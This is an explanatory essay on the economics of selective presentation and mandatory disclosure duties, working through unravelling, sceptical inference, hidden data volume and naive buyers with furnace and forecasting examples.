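# Mandatory disclosure and completeness duties as remedies for selective presentation

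## What is selective presentation, and what could a duty require?

Selective presentation is the practice of showing someone true facts chosen for their effect and leaving others out. It can arise wherever one party knows more than another and wants to influence the other's decision, as with a seller and a buyer, a drug company and a regulator, or an AI system and the person asking it for advice. A ban on false statements doesn't prevent it, since nobody has said anything false. The obvious remedy is a duty to disclose more, and economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether such a duty is necessary and how much good it does.

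Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks the reader to imagine buying a furnace from a salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Suppose this salesman knows twenty true facts about the model, including its fuel use, noise, repair record and cost against various rivals, and shows the buyer the three most favorable. The salesman is the advisor, the informed party who chooses what evidence to show. The buyer is the receiver, who has to decide based on that evidence.

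A made-up example shows how far three true facts can mislead. Suppose half of furnaces are good and half are poor, and a good furnace has sixteen favourable facts out of twenty, while a poor one has four out of twenty. If the salesman had chosen his three facts at random, all three would be favourable 140 times as often for a good furnace as for a poor one, and the buyer could be more than 99% sure that hers was good. But he chose the best three, and even a poor furnace has four favourable facts. He would have shown three favourable facts either way, so the buyer should still think there is a 50% chance that her furnace is good.

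### Verifiable evidence

The salesman's facts are verifiable evidence. He can withhold them but can't fake them, because the buyer can check any he shows. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the examples of a diamond's weight and the number of oranges in a box. A buyer can count the oranges, and a diamond seller can promise in writing to take the stone back if an objective party finds it lighter than he stated. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world isn't verifiable, because it is too vague to test.

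An advisor who must tell the truth still has a lot of choice about what to disclose. In Grossman's sense, the seller of a one-ounce diamond is truthful whether he says that it weighs at least half an ounce or says nothing.

It is much easier to check what an advisor shows than whether he has shown everything. The buyer can confirm that the furnace passed a noise test by reading the test report and perhaps calling the laboratory. But to rule out a second noise test that the furnace failed, she would need to know what was in the salesman's files, including anything he has thrown away. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, observes that the large datasets companies submit in drug approvals and merger cases are easier to verify as real than as complete.

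In Gao's model, a careful advisor exploits the gap by dropping observations until the remainder looks like the full dataset of a better product. The receiver can see how much data she has, but not how much the advisor started with. A furnace salesman with twenty mixed results could similarly hand over a smaller file, with a bad result or two left in, that looks just like the complete file for a better furnace that had been tested less thoroughly.

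### Unravelling

A receiver who can't check completeness can still reason about why the advisor left things out, and treat whatever he didn't show as probably unfavourable to his case. This defence is called sceptical inference, and it is surprisingly effective under the right conditions.

Suppose furnaces come in four equally common grades, worth $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $10,000 to the buyer. The seller knows the grade and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet. The buyer pays whatever she thinks the furnace is worth.

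1. If every seller kept quiet, a furnace would fetch the average over all four grades, $4,250. The seller of a grade 4 furnace can get $10,000 by proving its grade, so he does.
2. Silence now means grade 3 or lower, and the average over those three grades is about $2,333. The seller of a grade 3 furnace does better by proving that it is worth $4,000.
3. Silence now means grade 2 or 1, worth $1,500 on average, and the seller of a grade 2 furnace prefers to prove $2,000.
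4. Only grade 1 remains. Its seller can speak or not as he likes, because the buyer will offer him $1,000 in either case.

(These values make the grades drop out one at a time. With evenly spaced values several would go at once, and the end would be the same.)

In this process, called unravelling, sceptical inference leads every type of advisor except the worst to disclose voluntarily. In their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace the term to a 1978 work by Viscusi that used an example from labour markets. The general result comes from Grossman and from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). The numbered steps are steps in an argument, so nobody has to see the grade 4 sellers disclose first. The buyer doesn't need past dealings with the seller either, and only has to work out which sellers would gain by keeping quiet.

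Being vague doesn't help the advisor. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. If he says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty. If he says it holds at least six apples, she concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said at least seven. Grossman focused mainly on a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, since that seller has the strongest motive to mislead, and found that the argument holds even for this seller.

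Milgrom proves a version with many separate facts, which is closer to the salesman with his twenty. Write $\theta$ for the quality of the product, $x$ for everything the salesman knows and $r(x)$ for what he reports. The report may be as vague as he likes but must be true. The buyer purchases more when she expects higher quality, and the salesman's commission rises with what she buys. He always has the option of reporting everything, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full facts would:

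$$E[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge E[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If the buyer's estimates are correct given the salesman's reporting habits, averaging each side over everything he might know gives $E[\theta]$, the overall average quality. Since one side is never smaller than the other and their averages are the same, the two sides must be equal (except in cases of probability zero). The report therefore hides nothing that matters to the purchase. The salesman can't inflate a correct buyer's estimate in some cases without deflating it in others, and in those other cases he would rather have shown her everything.

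By this reasoning, the seller of a good furnace in the opening example shouldn't need a duty to make him disclose. He can show five favourable facts and the seller of a poor furnace can show only four, so showing five proves that his furnace is good. A buyer who sees only three can infer that the furnace is poor, because the seller of a good one would have shown her five.

The buyer's limited patience might stop him. Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the $k$ most favourable. The buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one she has seen, so she isn't fooled. Suppose there are twenty facts, she can take in three, and every furnace, good or poor, has at least three favourable ones. She then correctly puts the chance that a furnace is good at 50%, but she still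 can't tell the good furnaces from the poor ones.

### What unravelling assumes

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and describe several as strong. Four of them matter most for an advisor and a receiver.

The receiver has to know that the advisor is informed. Gao calls this crucial to the result, because an advisor who might have no evidence can withhold bad evidence and appear to have none. Milgrom's model goes further by letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he describes as an extreme form of the idea. He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, but left that to others.

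Grossman says outright that his theorem fails unless disclosure is free. In Dranove and Jin's summary of the later work, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose when disclosure has a cost. They mention that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings, while average ones say nothing.

The receiver also has to know what the advisor wants. A buyer knows that a salesman on commission wants to sell the furnace, so she can expect him to omit its drawbacks and correct for that. If she couldn't tell whether he was pushing the furnace or the heat pump next to it, she couldn't infer anything from his silence on fuel costs. Even sellers don't always want to look as good as possible. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, model two competing firms whose customers differ in how much they care about quality and about location. For some mixes of customers,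 a firm that proves its high quality makes the two products closer substitutes, which sets off a price war and lowers its own profit. The firm would then rather not disclose its quality, even though proof costs nothing.

Last, the receiver has to reason correctly about silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in an experiment that many people are not sceptical enough about what a sender withholds. A naive receiver, who draws no conclusion from silence, values a silent seller's product as average, so a seller whose product is worse than average does better to stay silent.

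Hotz and Xiao mention industry lobbying that would be odd if all four conditions usually held at once. Car dealers lobbied successfully in 1976 against federal rules on inspection and disclosure for used cars. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association fought a requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display hygiene grades, and in 2000 a hospital association opposed mandatory reporting of fatal and other serious medical errors. If nearly every firm were going to reveal its quality anyway, it is hard to see why trade associations would spend money fighting such rules. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a trade body may simply think a measure is bad, and the restaurant association did complain that the grades reduced complex issues to inspectors' subjective decisions. But the lobbying does suggest that these industries didn't expect customers to assume the worst about firms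 that stayed silent.

### Three kinds of duty

Where unravelling fails to bring out the information, a law or professional rule might require disclosure instead. Grossman distinguishes laws that forbid a seller to lie from laws that require him to disclose particular things. Only the second kind matters here, because the furnace salesman never lied. A rule could require at least three different things of him.

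A **findings duty** requires the advisor to disclose all the relevant results he holds. The furnace buyer would get the other seventeen facts and could tell which furnace she had by whether sixteen of the twenty were favourable or only four. She would learn more than under any other option, but she would also have to do the most work, since she would have twenty facts to read and may have patience for three. Somebody also has to decide which results are relevant. Gao observes that even under mandatory disclosure rules, the party submitting the dataset still largely chooses which observations belong in it.

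A **counterevidence duty** requires the advisor to present the strongest evidence against his own recommendation. This gives the buyer only one extra fact to consider, so it suits a receiver with little time. How much she learns depends on how much the facts differ in weight. In the example, a good furnace has four unfavourable facts and a poor one has sixteen, so hearing that a drawback exists leaves her estimate that the furnace is good at 50%. But if the worst thing about a good furnace is a noisy fan, and the worst thing about a poor one is a heat exchanger that cracks in its eighth winter, then one honest answer tells her which kind she is being offered. The duty therefore depends on the salesman picking the worst fact, which he has a strong incentive not to do.

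A **search duty** requires the advisor to disclose how he gathered the evidence, including what he tried and dropped. The disclosure changes how much weight the buyer should give the facts she already has, even though it adds none about the furnace. If the salesman had picked three tests blindly, run only those and shown all three results, the buyer's 99% would have been justified. If he ran twenty and showed three, 50% is correct. She sees the same three facts in both cases, so she can't know which number to use until she knows how he got them.

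A search duty also covers things that a findings duty can miss. The chart in Milgrom's example compares the furnace with some competing models. The salesman may have tried several sets of competitors, or several guesses about future fuel prices, and kept the version that favored his furnace. If he never filed the other versions, he may not "hold" them as results in any ordinary sense, and he could hand over all twenty of his facts without mentioning them.

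### Reliable inference and box-checking

Judging whether any of these duties works requires a standard for the receiver's beliefs. The standard used here is reliable inference, which means that her beliefs are right on average given what the advisor shows. For example, when a salesman of this kind presents three favourable facts, the furnace is good half the time. A buyer who sees the presentation and puts the chance that the furnace is good at 50% is drawing a reliable inference, while a buyer who puts it at 99% is not. If $m$ is what the advisor shows and $\theta$ is quality, the receiver's estimate of quality should equal $E[\theta \mid m]$, taking into account how the advisor chooses $m$.

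A receiver can meet this standard without being right about the furnace in front of her or knowing everything the advisor knows. The buyer at 50% meets it, though she still knows very little. A duty can therefore help either by correcting a belief that was wrong on average or by sharpening one that was right on average but imprecise.

A duty can also do neither. Box-checking is complying with the letter of a duty while leaving the receiver no better able to judge. Under a findings duty, the salesman might print his three favourite facts on a glossy card and put all twenty in an annex of several hundred pages. Under a counterevidence duty, he might admit that the furnace comes in only one colour. Under a search duty, he might state that he conducted an extensive review of the market. In each case, a naive buyer may well end up 99% sure, much as she would have with no duty.

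In 1981, Grossman described how a duty to disclose every material fact could make disclosures less informative. American securities law imposes this duty on issuers of new stock. If a purchase turns out badly, the buyer can sue, claim that the issuer left out something material, and search the issuer's records for evidence. Issuers therefore disclose an enormous amount at the start, some of it irrelevant. Buyers have to sort through it, and the disclosures may become so noisy that they no longer reveal the seller's quality. Grossman concluded that where sellers could disclose the truly material facts for free, everyone would be better off with no duty. He offered an argument without measurements, and urged extreme caution in extending it to costly disclosure. He also saw why legislators write such duties broadly. A house buyer can't list every possible defect, so a general duty makes the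 seller disclose those she wouldn't know to ask about.

Box-checking is hard to detect by examining the advisor. An inspector who compared the furnace salesman's annex with his files would find that it disclosed all twenty facts. To detect the failure, someone would have to ask the buyers how sure they are that they bought a good furnace, and compare their answers with how many of them did.

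## If people draw the right conclusion from silence, what does a duty add?

When unravelling is complete, a findings duty tells the receiver nothing new. A law could require the seller of a grade 1 furnace to state its grade, but the buyer has already inferred it from his silence. The law would add only paperwork and perhaps inspections. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, likewise conclude from the early models that mandatory rules are unnecessary if sellers can disclose credibly at no cost.

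The usual answer is that a duty helps buyers who don't draw the right conclusion from silence, and many don't. A duty may also help a buyer who reasons perfectly, because she can still end up knowing much less than the seller.

### An advisor who may have nothing to show

Unravelling requires the buyer to be sure that the salesman has evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) dropped that assumption. In both models, the advisor has a single piece of evidence with some probability, and otherwise none. According to Gao's summary, he discloses it only if it lies above a threshold.

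The threshold is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the value $v$ of a furnace be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability $p$ the salesman has a test report that proves $v$. Otherwise there is no report, and he knows no more than the buyer does. He can't prove that he has no report, and his commission rises with her estimate of the furnace. (Chance decides here whether he has a report. A salesman who can choose not to run the test poses a different problem.)

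Suppose he shows the report whenever $v$ is above some cut-off $t$. If he says nothing, there may be no report, which has probability $1-p$ and leaves the average value at ½. Or he may have a report of a value below $t$, which has probability $pt$ and an average value of $t/2$. A rational buyer weighs these and arrives at

$$E[v \mid \text{silence}] = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + pt}.$$

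A salesman whose report shows exactly $t$ must do equally well by showing it or keeping quiet, so $t$ has to equal this estimate. Multiplying out gives $pt^2 + 2(1-p)t - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive root is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p} - (1-p)}{p}.$$

The chance that the buyer meets silence then comes to exactly $\sqrt{1-p}$, and the rest of the table follows from that.

| Chance that the salesman has a report | Cut-off | Chance of silence | Share of silent salesmen who are hiding a report |
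|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Unravelling does begin in this market. At $p = 0.5$, every salesman with a report above 0.5 shows it, which lowers the buyer's estimate after silence to 0.417. Those with reports between 0.417 and 0.5 then show theirs, and the estimate falls to 0.414. It falls little further because the salesmen who really have no report keep up the average among the silent. In the last row of the table, only one salesman in a hundred has no report, but 9% of those who have one still withhold it.

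Salesmen with bad reports gain from silence. At $p = 0.9$, a salesman whose report shows 0.05 gets an estimate of 0.24 by keeping quiet. Salesmen with no report lose, because the buyer also puts their furnaces at 0.24, when she would put them at 0.5 if she could tell who they were. Salesmen who show good reports get exactly what their furnaces are worth. The buyer's estimates are right on average, but she knows less than she could. The average squared gap between her estimate and the true value is 0.083 if nobody shows anything, 0.019 with voluntary disclosure, and 0.008 if salesmen show every existing report. A findings duty that worked perfectly would remove more than half of the error that remains under voluntary disclosure, and would raise her estimate for salesmen with no report to 0.5.

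Enforcing the duty is harder, because an inspector also has to distinguish a salesman who has no report from one who falsely says he has none. Suppose the expected fine for concealment is as bad for the salesman as a 0.25 drop in the buyer's estimate. At $p = 0.5$, the cut-off falls from 0.41 to 0.19. But fewer silent salesmen are now hiding anything, so the buyer's estimate after silence rises to 0.44, which gives those with the worst reports more reason to stay silent. For every salesman with a report to disclose it, the expected fine has to be equivalent to a drop of 0.5, the difference between the worst furnace and the average one, whatever the value of $p$.

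### An advisor with an unknown amount of data

In Gao's model of large datasets, the receiver knows that the advisor has data but not how much. One example is the seller of a prediction algorithm, which might forecast rain. The algorithm can be good, medium or poor, and the seller knows which. These are the shares of days on which each kind produces each result:

| | Good | Medium | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
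| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Forecast rain, it rained | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast dry, it rained | 10% | 5% | 10% |

A seller might have 900 days of results from a poor algorithm, including 360 days that it correctly called dry. Correct dry forecasts make up 60% of a good algorithm's record, so he keeps all 360 in a file of 600 days. He deletes most of the false alarms and trims the correct rain forecasts and the missed rain until the proportions match those of a good algorithm. This removes 60 correct rain forecasts and leaves 120 mistakes in. The file looks exactly like the complete record of a good algorithm that ran for 600 days.

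A poor algorithm needs 1.5 times as much data as a good one to produce the same file, so how far the receiver trusts a file depends on its size. Suppose that only good and poor algorithms exist, in equal numbers, and that a seller may have up to 1,000 days of data, with 500 the most likely and the probability falling evenly on either side. Under Gao's formulas, a good-looking file of more than 667 days proves that the algorithm is good, since a poor one would have needed over 1,000 days. The receiver should put the chance that the algorithm is good at 73% for a file of 600 days, 57% for 500 days, and 31% for anything below 333 days.

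An honest seller with a good algorithm and 300 days of results therefore does badly. He truthfully discloses all his data, and the receiver's belief that his algorithm is good falls from 50% to 31%. A seller with 900 days of results from a poor algorithm raises it to 73%. In general, the receiver's doubt hurts sellers with little data or a good product and helps sellers with a lot of data and a bad product. Gao reaches this result in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, so it doesn't depend on assuming that she plays badly.

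With all three kinds in the market, a seller with the full 1,000 days can do better with a poor algorithm than with a medium one. The poor algorithm yields a good-looking file of 667 days. The medium one yields only 500, because it missed rain on just 50 days. A longer file would need more misses, and the seller can delete results but can't invent them.

The receiver can't detect omissions by studying the file, because in Gao's equilibrium every file matches what some honest advisor would have sent. The receiver can tell that something is missing only by knowing how much data there should have been. A receiver who expects advisors to have more data is more suspicious of any given file, since it could be a selection from a larger set.

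This makes a strong case for a duty to state the amount of data, which is a small part of a search duty. As the receiver's uncertainty about the amount shrinks to zero, the imitation disappears and she learns the truth. If she knows that the algorithm ran for 900 days, she can tell that a seller who shows only 600 is withholding results, and the seller of a good algorithm will show all 900 without being told to. The law therefore need only require disclosure of the total, because sceptical inference will lead sellers to disclose the results. The change is gradual, so even a rough figure helps.

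But she has to be able to check the figure. The seller with 900 days would like to report 600, and a duty that accepts his word achieves nothing. For a weather forecast, the date the algorithm went into service might be enough, because she can count the days herself. Checking is harder when the advisor decides what counts as an observation, since he can shrink the total by calling a bad month a trial run.

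Another remedy in Gao's model is to make the records more detailed while leaving the amount of data unknown. Splitting an outcome into finer categories never hurts the receiver, and it helps if good and poor products differ more in one of the new categories than in any of the old ones. If sellers needed three times the data to make a poor algorithm look like a good one, fewer of them could do it.

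### A receiver with only a few options

In the four-grade furnace market, the buyer paid a little more for anything a little better, so every seller above the worst had a reason to prove his grade. Many receivers can't respond so finely. A regulator approves a drug or rejects it, and a household buys one furnace or none. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when the receiver has only a few possible actions. The seller in the model always knows the quality and can prove it for free.

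In their example, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer buys the product if she expects a quality of at least 0.5 and adds an extra if she expects at least 0.75. In one version, the seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the product with the extra. If he always revealed the quality, his average profit would be 0.375.

He can do better by telling the buyer only which of three groups the product belongs to:

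- Below 0.25, she buys nothing.
- Between 0.3125 and 0.6875, she buys the product alone. The average in this group is exactly 0.5.
- Above 0.6875, or in the narrow band from 0.25 to 0.3125, she buys the product with the extra. The average in this group is exactly 0.75.

His average profit is now 0.5625, which is 50% higher. An informed buyer would refuse the products in the narrow band, yet they sell with the extra because he groups them with the best ones. A seller with a quality of 0.95 could prove it, but the buyer already buys everything he has to sell. The best product in the middle group has a quality of 0.6875, so proving it wouldn't get its seller to 0.75. No seller therefore has a reason to break away. The buyer's estimates are right on average, but she would have refused a third of her purchases if she had known the quality.

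Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this market. If the buyer assumes the worst about any vague claim, the good sellers will prove exactly what they have. If she assumes the average, they won't bother. Each assumption is correct given how sellers respond to it, so the buyer isn't naive in either case. Shishkin and colleagues show that the seller's equilibrium profit can be anywhere from what he earns under full disclosure to what he earns under the arrangement he likes best. We therefore can't use the theory to predict how much sellers will withhold in a real market. It does show that a findings duty can matter even when the evidence is free to disclose and everyone knows that the seller has it, because the duty rules out the equilibria in which he withholds it.

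### Reasons that don't depend on inference

Lawyers had a similar argument about company disclosure in 1984. American law requires companies that sell securities to the public to publish a great deal about themselves, but the unravelling result seemed to suggest that they would do so anyway. Coffee (1984), in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*, defended the duty. Easterbrook and Fischel (1984), in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, were much more doubtful about it. They started from the premise that a company needs capital and investors pay less for shares they know little about, so the company has its own reasons to tell them what they want to know.

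Coffee argued for mandatory disclosure partly because it reduces wasted effort. If a company keeps a fact to itself, many investors and analysts may each spend money looking for it, hoping to trade before the others do. One trader's profit from being first is largely another's loss, so most of the spending is a waste for investors as a group. If the company publishes the fact, they no longer need to search for it. Coffee also thought that analysts would do too little to check what companies publish, since an analyst can't keep the benefit of his research to himself once others see how he trades. Published information makes that checking cheaper.

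On Easterbrook and Fischel's premise, a company's own investors bear the cost of searching separately for the same facts, and will pay more for shares in a company that spares them the search. This gives the company an incentive to disclose even without a duty. The incentive works well for facts that matter only to its own investors, but less well for facts that also help others. A company's report on weak demand may be just as useful to its rivals and their investors, but the company can't charge them for it. Easterbrook and Fischel took seriously the possibility that each company may keep quiet for fear of helping competitors, even if all of them would be better off if all disclosed.

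The furnace trade could have the same problem. Suppose the salesman knows that a heat exchanger used in several brands tends to crack. His customer may infer from his silence that something is wrong with the model he is selling, and pay less for it. But the owners of the other brands never enter his shop, so they don't learn about the defect even if the customer draws the right conclusion.

Even when sellers report truthfully and in full, one may give fuel use per year and another per square metre of house, so every buyer has to convert the figures. A common format would save buyers that work. It may not require a law, because a stock exchange can impose a format on the companies it lists, and a trade association can do the same for its members. But private rules apply only to firms that join, and a firm that would look worse in a comparison has a reason to stay out.

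Coffee also objected that managers don't always want investors to think well of the company. Managers who plan to buy it themselves want a low share price and may withhold good news. An investor who doesn't know about the plan can't tell whether silent managers are withholding good news or bad. Tying managers' pay to the share price doesn't solve this, because they may gain more from buying the company cheaply than they lose in pay.

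### When disclosure costs money

So far, disclosure has been free, and more of it has been better for the receiver. Costs change the argument and can reverse it. Viscusi's 1978 work and Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, found that when sellers have to pay to prove their quality, only those above a threshold do. In the earlier market with values from 0 to 1, suppose every seller knows his furnace's value and proof costs 0.1. If sellers below $t$ keep quiet, a silent seller gets $t/2$. The seller at the cut-off is indifferent when $t - 0.1 = t/2$, so $t = 0.2$, and 80% of sellers pay for proof.

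That spending achieves nothing for the market as a whole. Buyers pay what they expect the furnace to be worth either way, so on average they break even. A seller who proves a value of 0.5 gets a higher price than by staying silent, but if nobody proved anything, sellers would receive the same 0.5 on average and save the cost. A duty would make the remaining 20% of sellers pay too, raising the average cost per furnace from 0.08 to 0.10. In Levin and colleagues' account, Jovanovic found that there is already too much disclosure in equilibrium, and that a small subsidy for sales *without* disclosure would improve matters.

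Information can't improve any decision in that example, because every furnace sells and it doesn't matter who gets it. In Levin and colleagues' model, two firms sell products that differ in quality and in something like flavour, and consumers differ in the flavour they prefer. Knowing the qualities helps consumers choose between the two products, but the firms still disclose more than would maximise total surplus (consumers' gains plus firms' profits). At a disclosure cost of 0.01, about 1% of the price, each firm discloses any quality above 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Total surplus would be highest if they disclosed only qualities above 0.54.

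The problem is that each firm decides whether to disclose after it has seen its quality. A firm with a fairly good product gains by proving it, but ignores that this lowers the price it could have charged by staying silent if its product had turned out worse. If the firms could commit to a policy beforehand, with the same disclosure cost, they would disclose only qualities above 0.85, which is too little. Competition isn't a substitute for a duty here either, since a cartel that owned both products would disclose more than the two rivals do.

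Consumer surplus, however, keeps rising as a planner requires more disclosure, so a consumer group that campaigns for a duty and an economist who opposes it may both be right about the model. Levin and colleagues also tried counting part of the disclosure cost as a payment to someone else, such as an advertising firm, rather than a loss to society. This can reverse the result, but only under extreme assumptions. By their formulas, at a disclosure cost of 0.01, firms would disclose too little only if less than about 2% of that cost were a real loss.

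This result applies only so far, because Levin and colleagues assume the products' basic value is so high that every consumer buys one, and is right to, even at the lowest quality. In their model, disclosure therefore can't prevent a mistaken purchase. Preventing one could be the main benefit of disclosure for a drug that may not work or a furnace whose heat exchanger cracks. The price may not protect the receiver either, because a patient who takes a useless drug on bad advice doesn't pay less for having been unsure that it would work.

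The cost of disclosure also depends on whether a firm must produce new evidence or only release what it already has. Levin and colleagues give the example of a firm that learns that its drug, approved for one condition, also works for another. The firm can't advertise the second use without running costly trials, which they count as a cost of disclosure. A duty to produce that kind of proof could easily cost more than it is worth. Releasing the results of a finished trial, or stating how many patients it enrolled, is far cheaper.

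## What does a duty do for people who miss what silence means?

The case for a findings duty looks stronger when buyers don't reason perfectly, but it depends on what they get wrong. Suppose the furnace salesman withholds a bad test report. One buyer never wonders why he hasn't mentioned any tests. Another would learn nothing from the report because she doesn't know what a combustion efficiency of 78% means. A third could understand it but is too busy with a leaking roof and a mortgage application to read it. A duty would put the report in front of all three, but only the first buyer is sure to benefit.

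### Buyers who ignore silence

An invented example shows how much these buyers lose. The value of a furnace is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every seller knows the value of his furnace and can prove it for free. A share $n$ of buyers is naive and values a silent seller's furnace at the average, 0.5, while the rest are sceptical. The price is the average of what buyers are willing to pay. (This fits shares, which optimists and pessimists trade with each other, better than it fits furnaces, but it keeps the sums short.)

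If sellers below some cut-off $t$ stay silent, the sceptical buyers value their furnaces at $t/2$. A seller right at the cut-off must do equally well by speaking or keeping quiet, so

$$t = n\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-n)\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t = \frac{n}{1+n}.$$

When half of buyers are naive, a third of sellers stay silent. Naive buyers value the silent sellers' furnaces at 0.5, although they are worth 0.17 on average. These furnaces all sell for 0.33, including any that are worthless.

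Sceptical buyers aren't misled by silence, but they can't tell the silent sellers apart. The average squared gap between belief and true value is 0.003 for sceptical buyers and 0.040 for naive buyers. A findings duty brings both figures to zero if everyone reads and understands what sellers disclose. Most of the benefit goes to naive buyers, whose beliefs were wrong on average as well as imprecise.

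Unravelling can still work fairly well when a few buyers are naive. If 10% of buyers are naive, only 9% of sellers stay silent. In the market where some salesmen have no test report, the cut-off for staying silent is just as high when only 1% of them lack one. Those salesmen make up 10% of the silent ones, so they raise the price of silence as much as 10% naive buyers do.

Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, list five laboratory studies, published between 1989 and 2019, that support Jin and colleagues' finding that people trust silence too much. They also mention film studios that release bad films without showing them to critics first, a practice that seems to fool cinema-goers systematically.

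Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, cite the example of salad dressing. Before 1994, American makers could choose whether to print the fat content, and the brands that printed it were mostly low in fat. After labelling became compulsory, fattier dressings lost market share. This suggests that some shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, since the labels would otherwise have told them little. Other shoppers may have been sceptical already and switched because the labels showed which of the previously unlabelled dressings were the fattiest.

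Some buyers don't know there is anything to disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient. Aware consumers know about the ingredient but not how harmful it is, while unaware consumers have never heard of it. A naive buyer who assumes a furnace is average at least has the average right, but an unaware consumer assumes no harm at all. If the firm tells aware consumers that the harm is low, some unaware consumers will also learn about the ingredient and want less of the product. The more unaware consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose. It is more likely to disclose if it can target its advertising at aware consumers.

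Li and colleagues compare a duty to reveal that the ingredient is present with a duty to reveal its level as well. The firm would never voluntarily reveal only the ingredient's presence. If the product will be sold regardless, more disclosure is better for consumers. But a duty to reveal the level may make the product unprofitable to launch, which can leave consumers worse off than if they had learned only that the ingredient was present. If the firm does launch, though, that duty gives it the strongest incentive to reduce the harm.

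### Buyers who can't understand the disclosure

Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, study a market in which only some customers can understand what a seller discloses. As Daughety and Reinganum explain in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, the other customers can still see the seller's price and whether he has disclosed. If most customers understand the disclosure, those who don't can infer that a product is good when its seller discloses and charges a high price. The seller of a poor product who did the same would lose all the customers who understood.

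If too few customers understand what sellers disclose, a high price no longer convinces the rest that a product is good. In an invented example, half of furnaces are good and worth $10,000, half are poor and worth $4,000, and none cost anything to make. Only 20% of buyers can read a test report. If no seller discloses, everybody pays $7,000. A seller with a good furnace who hands over his report and asks $10,000 can count on selling only to that 20%. The rest would have to trust his price, which would be unwise because the seller of a poor furnace could also hand over his report and ask $10,000. If they trusted the price, he would lose only the 20% who can read the report and would still average $8,000 per customer, more than the $7,000 he gets by staying silent.

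If 80% of buyers can read the report, the seller of a poor furnace would average only $2,000 this way, so nobody needs to suspect him of trying it. If only 20% can, the seller of a good furnace could try asking just under $8,750, a price that the seller of a poor one would gain nothing by copying. But that works only if the buyers who can't read the report can do this calculation.

Now suppose the law requires every seller to hand over his report, and 20% of buyers can read it. Sellers of good furnaces can go on charging $7,000 and selling to everyone. (If a higher price convinced the buyers who can't read the report, sellers of poor furnaces would charge it too.) Sellers of poor furnaces also ask $7,000, but the 20% refuse to buy, so they average $5,600 per customer. The outcome differs for each group:

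- Buyers who can read the report get a $10,000 furnace for $7,000 half the time, and turn down the poor ones.
- Buyers who can't read it pay $7,000 for a furnace worth $7,000 on average, exactly as they did before.
- Sellers earn less on average, because those with poor furnaces lose customers.

Fishman and Hagerty also conclude, in the published abstract, that when voluntary disclosure fails, a duty to disclose benefits informed customers, does not affect uninformed ones and harms the seller. In another abstract of the same article, however, they claim that a duty benefits some and possibly all customers, and may also benefit firms. In both abstracts, they expect to find disclosure duties where information is hard to understand, because sellers are least likely to volunteer it there. The published abstract should be awkward for anyone who defends such a duty as protection for the least expert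 customers, since those customers gain nothing.

The example does suggest how a more readable report could help even the buyers who don't understand it. If the law made the report easy enough that more than 60% of buyers understood it, the seller of a poor furnace would earn more by selling to everyone at $4,000 than by charging $10,000 to the buyers who still didn't understand it. Those buyers could then infer from a $10,000 price that the furnace was good, as long as they noticed the price and thought about it. They would pay full value for the furnace, so they wouldn't gain any money on average, but they would know what they were buying.

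### Buyers with no attention to spare

Hirshleifer and colleagues let people miss disclosures as well as silences. A share $d$ of the audience takes in what a seller discloses, and a share $w$ notices when he says nothing and works out why. Anyone who misses either keeps the prior belief. They assume that $d$ is at least as large as $w$, because people notice something that happens more easily than something that doesn't. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sellers stay silent below

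$$t = \frac{d-w}{2d-w}.$$

If everyone reads disclosures, so that $d=1$ and $w=1-n$, this is the earlier formula for naive buyers. But if some people also miss disclosures, sellers disclose more, because the seller of a poor furnace loses less by telling the truth when part of the audience doesn't read the disclosure. Suppose half the audience notices silence. A third of sellers stay silent if everyone reads disclosures, but none do if only half the audience reads them.

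The amount that sellers disclose is a poor guide to what buyers know. The average squared gap between the price and the true value is 0.012 when a third of sellers stay silent and everyone reads what the others disclose. It is 0.021 when every seller discloses but half the audience doesn't read the disclosures. A findings duty would not help in the second case, because sellers already disclose everything.

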